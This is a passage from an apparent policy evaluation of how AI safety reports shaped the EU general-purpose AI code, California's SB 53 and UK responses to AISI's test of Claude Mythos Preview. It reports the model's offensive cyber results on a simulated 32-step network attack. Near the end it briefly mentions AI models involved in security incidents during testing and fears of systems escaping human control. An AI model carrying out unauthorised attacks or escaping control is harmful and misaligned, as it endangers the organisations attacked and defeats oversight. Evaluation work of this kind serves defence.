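| Manipulation | Disinformation | Manipulation of public opinion | Listed | Listed | Listed |
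| AI that automates AI research | Models training other models | Discussed | Listed | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Listed | Listed if illegal and large-scale | An example to consider |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Not listed | To consider | An example to consider |

The 2025 edition of the report came out on 29 January, between the second and third drafts. The drafters still had more than five months to use it. But their main change to the list after January was to demote discrimination, which the report covered in its chapter on bias, so on that point they moved away from the report.

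### Where the drafts cite the report

The chairs said that when they chose the risks in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they considered, among other things, whether major international documents sufficiently recognised a risk. They gave four examples of such documents: the G7's Hiroshima process code of conduct for AI developers, the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI, and an OECD paper.

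This citation is more informative than an ordinary footnote because the chairs described how they had used the documents. It still reveals little about the interim report in particular, because a risk could pass the test on the basis of the other three documents, and the chairs also considered how fast the harm could spread, whether it was reversible and whether a company could assess it. They also had a legal reason to mention international work, since Article 56 of the Act calls for the code to take international approaches into account. The chairs had already acknowledged that instruction in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

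Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) dropped the citation from the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote only that the four specified risks take "international approaches" into account. In the same chapter, they did name a report that they wanted companies to use, a study by the research organisation RAND on protecting AI models from theft.

### Chemical and biological weapons, from the Act to the code

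The wording on weapons shows that the code's list came from Recital 110 of the Act, which raises the concern that AI could lower "barriers to entry" for the development, design, acquisition or use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That passage follows the G7's code of conduct of October 2023 almost word for word. It cannot have come from the International AI Safety Report, because the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the report's interim version.

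In the second draft, the chairs gave the example of a model "significantly lowering the barriers of entry" for attackers who want to design, develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They kept the recital's key phrase and all four of its activities. They also kept radiological and nuclear weapons, although the chapter in the 2025 edition of the report is about biological and chemical attacks. If the drafters had worked mainly from the report, they would have had to add radiological and nuclear weapons themselves.

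The final definition is broader than the recital. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and it includes models that greatly increase the damage an attacker could do, not only those that make an attack easier. The report may have encouraged these additions, but some developers' safety policies already separated help for novices from help for experts, so those policies are another likely source.

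The code's main contribution was a procedure. Suppose a company has trained a model that is much better at chemistry than its previous one. Under the code, it must treat weapons as a systemic risk, even if it considers an attack unlikely. It then describes how an attack might happen and tests the model, perhaps by comparing novices who have access to it with novices who don't. Its testers must be at least as good as the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

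The company compares the results with "tiers" of capability that it has defined in advance, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead. It sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, or within 15 business days afterwards if the Office agrees that the company is acting in good faith.

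Parts of this procedure resemble ideas in the International AI Safety Report. The tiers work like the "if-then" commitments that Vaishnaw praised, and the code calls for precautions when the science is incomplete, which is one side of the report's evidence dilemma. Both ideas predate the report. Companies were using capability thresholds in 2023, and the code's second draft traces the precautionary principle to an EU treaty.

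There is stronger evidence that the Bletchley Declaration influenced EU law. Recital 110 of the Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Declaration, which governments had agreed a month before EU negotiators settled the Act's main terms. The phrase was probably carried over from the Declaration, but that is a diplomatic text, not a report. The summit's scope document had already named misuse and loss of control, so the shared phrase does not show that the British discussion papers influenced the Act.

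### The same experts in both projects

Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical ways to reduce risk, while also chairing the international report. One of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, whose name comes first on the report's interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote that version, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

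The two projects overlapped closely. Bengio and his fellow chairs published the second draft of the code two weeks after his team finished writing the 2025 edition of the report. He already knew the report's contents and could have raised them in meetings about the code.

This makes influence through people likely, but it does not separate the report's influence from that of the people who wrote it. Bengio had warned publicly about loss of control before he began work on the report, and the AI Office could have appointed him without it. He also had less direct responsibility for the list of risks than it might seem, because Working Group 2, under Matthias Samwald, had the task of identifying them. However, the three groups on systemic risk presented their part of the second draft together, and the chairs of all three put their names to the final chapter.

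The report could have had its own effect on the code in two ways. Writing it required Bengio and Privitera to review a large body of research and answer comments from many experts, which may have changed their views or prepared them better. It may also have helped Privitera, who was much less famous than Bengio, get his post. Earlier evaluations of foresight found similar effects. For instance, the British obesity report's researchers later guided the panels that oversaw the government's strategy. But no drafter is on record as saying that the report changed a particular provision of the code.

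The evidence that the report influenced the list of risks therefore reaches the grade of citation. The chairs' explanation in the second draft is close to testimony, because they took part in the decision and said how they had used the interim report. But it is weak, since two of them had led work on the report and the chairs named no risk that they included because of it. The report and the code both use the terms "cyber offence" and "loss of control", but these are too common to count as carried-over content. The list would probably have been much the same without the report.

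### Objections to the list of risks

A week after the third draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the list neglected fundamental rights. The drafters had left out discrimination and privacy, though recital 110 names both and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

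The drafters did not restore discrimination to the specified risks. In the final chapter, they instead told companies to look for other systemic risks using a longer set of examples, including discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment and threats to democracy.

A company that follows the code must always analyse the risk of cyber attacks, but it can stop analysing discrimination if it concludes that the risk is not systemic. It could plausibly argue this, because much weaker models also discriminate and the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The drafters' choice fits that part of the definition, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own model threatens people's rights, which is a good reason for CDT's concern.

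The AI Office had a different reservation. It wrote in a note in the second draft that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, not only for those that sign the code.

Companies objected more broadly, and Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The chairs had made some concessions during the drafting. For example, after some respondents complained that it would be onerous to make reports for the AI Office match a company's internal documents, the chairs removed the requirement. They recorded both the complaint and the change in the second draft, so there is better evidence that this feedback changed the code than that the International AI Safety Report did.

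The chairs also shared some of the worries about scope. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

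### Qualified alerts and the missing foresight unit

The Act also formally links risk monitoring to regulatory decisions. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model, if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk duties.

The second kind of alert could apply to a capable model that falls below the computing threshold. If a developer used much less computing power to build a model that matched the best ones, the Act would not presume that the model had high-impact capabilities. The panel could still alert the AI Office, and the Commission could then decide that the duties applied.

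After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model itself. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it may ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it cannot easily claim that it was not warned.

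The Act delayed these enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. This route has no grade because it is not established whether the panel has sent an alert or the Commission has used the powers against a provider. In principle, the route meets two of the conditions that earlier evaluations associated with influence, because the warning has a named owner who has a decision to make.

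An alert must concern a specific model, so a general survey such as the International AI Safety Report cannot trigger one by itself, but the panel's members could use it as evidence. The report could also reach companies through the code, which requires them to take account of relevant information from the panel, the AI Office and any other initiative the Office endorses when they look for systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues give the international network of AI safety institutes as an example of such an initiative.

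The chairs doubted that the AI Office could keep up with the evidence. In their July 2025 statement, they praised its staff but said there were too few of them and that urgent deadlines took up their time. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what these meant for the Office. They asked the Commission to create a technical foresight unit and to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

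## California's expert report and its frontier AI law

On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which made California the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Three months earlier, experts he had asked for advice published a report recommending many of the same measures. The bill already existed by then in a much narrower form. Comparing the drafts gives good evidence that the report changed the law's contents, but little evidence that California would have had no law without the report.

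### The veto and the request for advice

State Senator Scott Wiener had proposed a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, assess its risks before release and hire an outside auditor. It would also have created a state board to oversee the rules and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Assembly passed it 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

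Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether people used a model in high-risk settings.

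That month he asked three experts to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft on 18 March 2025. It received more than 60 comments and published the final version on 17 June.

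### What the Working Group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) did not support or oppose any particular bill. It argued for a "trust but verify" approach. Because companies know the most about their own models, it said, the state should make them publish more of what they know and help outsiders check it. On an openness index used in the report, developers averaged 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models in use.

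The group wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and how their models are used after release. It also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because many companies' terms of service forbid safety testing and expose researchers to bans or legal action.

The group suggested protecting whistleblowers who report serious risks even when nobody has broken a law, such as an employee who reveals that a company released a model without following its own safety policy. It also favoured a system in which developers must report certain incidents and users may do so voluntarily. The list of incidents should be short at first, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones.

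The last recommendations concerned thresholds, the tests that determine which companies a law covers. The group advised against relying only on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to estimate early but a poor guide to risk. It also warned against general measures of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models. It said lawmakers should be able to change whatever test they choose.

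The group based its argument for requiring disclosure partly on the example of tobacco companies, which suppressed research into the harm their products caused. Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. The group replied in the final report that it was not suggesting AI companies had the same motives. The argument for disclosure does not depend on bad motives, since even an honest company may stop publishing information if its competitors do not publish theirs.

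### From the international report to a California bill

Bommasani and colleagues took much of their account of AI's abilities and dangers from the International AI Safety Report, including its three categories of risk and its definition of AGI. They also adopted its evidence dilemma, and in response they recommended policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting, which a legislature could act on. Bommasani had helped write the international report, and Bengio reviewed the California draft.

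SB 53 repeats a scientific judgement about AI risks but omits its caveat. Summarising the international report, the California group listed "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" among risks with "unclear but growing evidence". The findings at the start of SB 53, in which the legislature gives its reasons, name the same three dangers but refer only to "growing evidence". The drafters also left out large-scale effects on jobs, which were on the group's list.

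Legislative staff also used the international report directly. In its July analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report's evidence dilemma on the first page and used its risk categories to explain the bill's purpose.

### The bill before and after the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By late February it was mainly a whistleblower protection bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The 27 March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed, contained those protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research that SB 1047 had also proposed. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May.

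Wiener added the transparency rules on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. The table's July column also includes amendments he accepted at a committee hearing on 16 July.

| Subject | Working Group's advice | Bill in March 2025 | Bill in July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of risks that break no law | Protection for reporting critical risks | Covers employees and contractors | Contractors removed |
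| CalCompute | None | Included | Included | Included |
| Safety practices | Publish them | Nothing | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model | Kept |
| Models used inside the company | Oversee internal testing as well as released models | Nothing | Publish risk assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports by developers, voluntary ones by users | Nothing | Reports to the Attorney General | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
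| Changing who is covered | Keep thresholds adaptable | Nothing | Attorney General can change the definition | Department of Technology can only recommend changes |
| Outside checks | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | Nothing | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits or protection for researchers |
| Training data and later use of models | Publish more | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

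The strongest match is in the rules for changing who is covered. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed three practical questions about any threshold: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. Under the July bill, the Attorney General was to consider the same three points in the same order. The bill also used the group's unusual term "external verifiability", so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

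The July bill also matched the report in detail on outside evaluators. The group wanted the public to know how much access evaluators had before a model's release, whether they were independent, and whether the developer limited what they could disclose. The bill required developers to publish all three. The September amendments removed some of this detail, but the July version shows how closely the drafters had followed the report.

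The bill's findings name the Working Group and repeat five of its eight main principles almost word for word. In one of the five, the group had called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information "key instruments" for transparency. The drafters copied that sentence but removed the reference to third-party evaluations, which would have committed the legislature to outside testing.

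The committee tried to fill that gap with the yearly audits, which it presented as a way to carry out the group's advice. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol, whereas the group had mainly wanted independent researchers to look for dangers the company might have missed. A company could have passed its audit with a protocol that overlooked a serious risk. Even these audits were gone by September, unsurprisingly, given how few qualified auditors there were.

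### Where the bill departed from the report

Some similarities between the report and the law are weaker evidence of influence than they appear. The bill's sponsors said the whistleblower rules mirrored a recommendation in the report. But Wiener had made SB 53 a whistleblower bill by February, before the draft report came out, and SB 1047 had already contained such protections.

The committee also used the report selectively. It justified a second test, annual revenue of more than $100 million, by quoting the report's warning against relying on computing power alone. It took the revenue figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic. But Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against general measures of company size, although they accepted small-business exemptions meant to help start-ups. The revenue test serves that aim, but it also lets a small company with a dangerous model escape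 the main duties.

The signed law sets the revenue test higher still. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), developers with a model above the computing threshold must publish a limited report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the full set of duties. The legislature also used numerical thresholds, such as $1 billion in damage, to define catastrophic risk. The committee linked that definition to the group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what earlier technologies pose, but that advice does not imply any particular figure.

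The later amendments mostly weakened the bill. According to a further analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and stopped requiring companies to publish their assessments of models used internally. In July the committee had defended that requirement by quoting the group's view that oversight is critical for both internal testing and a model's external outputs. The Legislature also barred cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

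### Who credited the report

Wiener said SB 53 drew recommendations from "Governor Newsom's working group report". The bill's sponsors called the report its "foundation", and the committee wrote that the bill sought to implement the report's recommendations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) concluded that the law adopted key elements of the report.

Newsom's signing statement echoes the expert report. Bommasani and colleagues had written that California could provide "a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states and referred to "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". Somebody in his office had probably read that passage, although this doesn't show which provisions he cared about.

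Wiener's testimony is more useful because he wrote the bill and did not commission the report. However, he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last attempt, so he had good reason to present the new bill as the idea of the governor's own experts. The detailed matches in the July text make his claim more credible.

### Other explanations for the law

Wiener and his allies had wanted a frontier AI law long before the report. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action announced in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that supporters would continue working on legislation. The last two groups later sponsored SB 53. Given this support and a legislature that had already passed a stricter bill, another attempt was likely regardless of what the experts wrote.

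The companies' positions had also changed, but only partly. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had resisted SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53, but several trade associations still opposed it or asked for changes. The Chamber of Progress, for example, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies would have to plan for speculative dangers. Where opposition did soften, it may have been because SB 53 was milder. It mostly required large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, as many had already promised to do.

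The report could also have given Newsom political cover. In 2024 he had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and did not take into account the settings in which they were used. SB 53 did little to answer either objection. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, with an added revenue test, and its duties do not depend on the setting in which a model is used. The yearly review of its definitions does partly provide the adaptability he had asked for. He could cite the report to argue that the new bill had the scientific basis the old one lacked. He may also have found SB 53 acceptable because it did not ban releases, require a shutdown switch or create a new regulator.

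These explanations are compatible with real influence. Newsom may have used the report symbolically, as cover for signing the law, while Wiener may have used it instrumentally, to decide what the law should contain.

### What a bill without the report might have looked like

Without the report, California might have enacted only the March text, a short bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously before Wiener expanded it, so a narrow version would probably have reached the governor. Wiener might instead have revived more of SB 1047 and risked a second veto. The requirements for published safety protocols and incident reports could have come from a New York bill, which contained both. The three questions about thresholds and the detailed disclosures about evaluators are much less likely to have appeared.

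The bill's March text is an imperfect guide, however, because Wiener knew that the report was coming and may have kept the bill small until he could cite it. The draft report, public since March, already covered transparency, incidents and thresholds, but he waited for the final version, which suggests that the group's official standing mattered to him as well as its ideas. Another possible explanation for the timing is that on 1 July the US Senate removed a proposed block on state AI laws from a federal bill.

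The evidence that the report shaped the contents of SB 53 meets the counterfactual grade. The earlier draft lacks the transparency rules, the later one contains distinctive material from the report, and Wiener, the bill's author, says he used it. There is only testimony that the report is why California has a frontier AI law at all, because Wiener had been trying to pass one since 2024.

### New York, Illinois and later California laws

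New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) did not originate with the California report. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned that legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills to require companies to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. By mid-July 2025, both houses of New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in SB 53, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

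At that stage, New York's bill was influencing California's. The Assembly committee compared the two bills and questioned whether a 15-day deadline was too slow. Wiener then agreed to a 24-hour deadline for incidents that threaten life, which is in the signed law. The committee also cited the audits in New York's bill when it proposed adding audits to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Any influence the report had on the final New York law therefore probably came through SB 53.

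The only evidence that the report influenced Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 and California's further laws of September 2026 is that they came after it. By then legislators had SB 53 to copy, and a statute is easier to adapt than a set of principles. Illinois had also been considering its own bill before the Working Group finished its report.

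## The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, only eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, British ministers cited AISI's test of the model in an open letter to business. They repeated AISI's findings, which is good evidence that its work shaped what they wrote. However, they asked companies to do almost exactly what ministers had asked for six months earlier, and financial regulators had begun discussing the model before AISI published its results.

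### What AISI had published before

AISI published its first test results in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The tests covered models already on the market and measured their abilities in cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, their capacity to act autonomously, and the strength of their safeguards. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) summarised the results, including the finding that even basic tricks could get round the safeguards.

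AISI's chair said its core work was informing policymakers, but also repeated the government's view that premature regulation could damage innovation. The main official response announced at the time was an AISI programme to make society more resilient to AI. The chair justified the programme by arguing that many risks depend on where people use a model, which the tests had not measured.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave officials more evidence. The AI Security Institute reported that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute also asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for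 those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet.

A few weeks later, on 6 January 2026, the government published a £210 million plan to protect public services from cyber attacks. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services* attributed the plan to the growing range of online threats and the move of services online. Officials must have begun preparing a plan of that size before the Trends Report came out. The October 2026 Budget included £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but the only evidence linking that money to AISI's biology results is that it came after them. The clearest official use of the Trends Report came in April 2026, when ministers used its eight-month figure as a baseline.

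### What AISI found in April

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, on capture-the-flag tasks. In these tasks, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete these before April 2025.

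Each of those tasks tests a skill in isolation, so AISI also used a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three successes show that a model can finish, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

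The network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems under those conditions, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, which included industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT section.

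AISI advised organisations to take conventional precautions: installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems properly and keeping logs. It also recommended Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic security run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

### From the announcement to the letters

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs about it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

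On Sunday 12 April the Financial Times reported that officials from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury were in talks with the NCSC about weaknesses in critical IT systems, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that by Monday the Bank was planning to discuss the model with financial firms at its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group.

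AISI published its results that week, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. On Tuesday evening OpenAI announced that it was expanding its own programme to give security specialists access to its models. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, dated their open letter to business leaders Wednesday 15 April. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that it coincided with a letter in the Financial Times in which Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, urged organisations to raise their security standards.

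The communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April. On 22 April the Bank's resilience group met and declared the financial sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 23 April the Bank and the industry body UK Finance urged banks and insurers to use AI to strengthen their defences (Davidson, *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, but the first gives little sign that AISI's results had alarmed the group.

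On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury warned jointly that current frontier models exceeded the cyber capabilities of a skilled human practitioner. This claim was broader than AISI's in April. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) links the warning to Anthropic's agreement to brief members of the international Financial Stability Board at the request of the Bank's governor. The Bank was therefore seeking information from the developer as well as from the government's own testers.

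The first talks among regulators came before AISI published its results, so the publication cannot have prompted them, though results shared privately might have. AISI had recently written a joint blog post with the NCSC, so it could easily have shared early findings with the officials who were advising the Bank.

### "Substantially" and "incrementally"

*AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) stated that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Six days later, Ofcom's letter *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) cited the same evaluation but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any AISI had assessed before.

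In its published account, AISI reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks, using neither adverb. Ofcom's "incrementally" suits the capture-the-flag results, which concern exploiting vulnerabilities, and the ministers' adverb suits the simulated attacks. Ofcom probably adapted the ministers' sentence and changed the adverb, by choice or by mistake, since the rest of its comparison follows theirs closely. Natalie Black, the Ofcom director who signed the letter, may have had the difference between the two kinds of test in mind, but "incrementally" fits badly with the "clear escalation in capability" she described in her next sentence.

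The ministers' sentence may have come directly from AISI, which is part of Kendall's department. They wrote of models that "we" had assessed, although AISI had assessed them.

Neither letter mentioned that the simulated network had no defenders. That caveat matters most to the large, well-protected firms among the readers, because AISI had acknowledged that it had not shown Mythos Preview could break into their systems.

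### Every four months or every eight

Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that, according to AISI, frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, "compared to every 8 months previously". The eight-month figure matches the Trends Report. AISI did not give a doubling time in its evaluation of Mythos. It published more detail in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which includes an estimate AISI had made internally in February and figures it calculated from the work of METR, a research non-profit.

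| Estimate | What the testers measured | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, December 2025 | Length of cyber tasks | About 8 months, as an upper bound |
| AISI's internal estimate, February 2026 | Length of cyber tasks, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, without Mythos | Length of software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| The same calculation, with Mythos | Length of software tasks, since late 2024 | 4 months |

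The ministers were right that AISI's estimate had fallen by nearly half. But they gave the new figure as four months, while AISI's figure for cyber tasks was 4.7. Only the calculation from METR's data with Mythos included gives exactly four months. Kendall and Jarvis may have rounded AISI's figure down, used METR's results or seen an estimate that AISI has not published.

The difference between a doubling time of 4.7 months and one of four months adds up over a year. If models can complete tasks that take a person one hour, a year later they could complete tasks of nearly three hours with a doubling time of eight months, about six hours with 4.7 months, and eight hours with four.

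The ministers also referred too broadly to "frontier model capabilities", when AISI had measured the length of self-contained cyber tasks. Their comparison may exaggerate the acceleration, because AISI had presented eight months as an upper bound, and the true doubling time may already have been shorter in 2025. However, the ministers had a basis for the claim, because AISI did describe its February estimate as an acceleration.

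By May the newest models were too good for AISI to measure precisely. Only six of its cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. A later version of the model finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it finished the simulation that the April version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Kendall and Jarvis had therefore been right to expect similar capabilities from other companies. AISI still could not tell whether the two models were the start of a faster trend.

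The four-month figure is some of the best evidence that AISI influenced the letter, because the ministers attributed it to AISI before AISI had published the estimates behind it. They had probably received the figure privately. If so, part of AISI's influence came from its continuing work on trends rather than from the Mythos test.

### The advice stayed the same

In October 2025, six months before the test, UK ministers wrote to every company in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, the largest firms on the London stock market. In the *Ministerial letter on cyber security to leading UK companies* (2025), they asked companies to make cyber risk a priority for the board, join the NCSC's Early Warning service and require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains.

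In April, Kendall and Jarvis made much the same requests, this time of every business, and added advice on incident planning and insurance. They acknowledged that AI-driven attacks called for the same steps as traditional ones. This was a reasonable conclusion from the test, because AISI had shown that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems, and basic security strengthens those defences. The test gave ministers a more urgent reason for their advice but did not change the advice itself.

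Ofcom went a little further, though it created no new duty. It told operators to assess the risks from frontier AI in line with their existing security duties, and said it would contact them to check on their progress.

On 22 April Jarvis invited businesses to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge and announced £90 million for cyber resilience over three years. He mentioned AISI's test of Mythos in the same speech (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). But ministers had probably planned at least the pledge before they heard of Mythos. It consisted of the three requests from October 2025 (Professional Security, *Cyber Resilience Pledge*, 2026), and the UK government said the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, had already written to more than 180 companies about it. The government also said the £90 million would go through existing schemes.

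More than 60 organisations had signed by the July launch, according to *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026). Even if all of them had received Lloyd's letter, they would be only about a third of the companies she wrote to. In April signatories were to require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains, but by July they only had to take "a risk-based approach" to requiring it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Businesses across Britain sign up to Cyber Resilience Pledge*. However, under the July version, all board members were asked to complete the NCSC's training.

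In the same announcement, the department repeated almost word for word the April letter's description of how AI helps attackers. It also reported that the NCSC had handled 204 nationally significant incidents in a year, up from 89 the year before. Those incidents would have justified a pledge even without a new AI model.

It is not known whether the April letter led more businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials. The number of signatures does not show this, and any rise in certificates might be due as much to the October 2025 letter or to the ransomware attacks on British retailers that year.

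### The plan, the Bill and the Budget

Kendall and Jarvis promised in April to publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government had meant to publish it by the end of 2025. Ministers postponed it in July 2026, when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and by late November officials were aiming for 9 December. If capabilities really double every four months, they would have doubled almost twice between the letter and that date. A House of Lords committee said in November that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks from hostile states.

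The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for critical services, is even older. Officials finished its core provisions in 2022, and the government does not expect to enforce it until 2028. On 12 October 2026 ministers said they would consider using the Bill and related rules against AI risks, for instance through reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that AISI and the NCSC were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

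Any link between these proposals and the April test is weak. AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack, whereas in October ministers were also worried about systems escaping human control. Concern had grown between April and October after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Those incidents better explain the interest in loss of control.

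They may also explain much of the spending in the October Budget. The Chancellor, John Healey, gave AISI an additional £120 million over four years, on top of the £240 million it had received in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Martin also lists £70 million for a centre at the NCSC to find vulnerabilities, £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents acting autonomously, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix security weaknesses.

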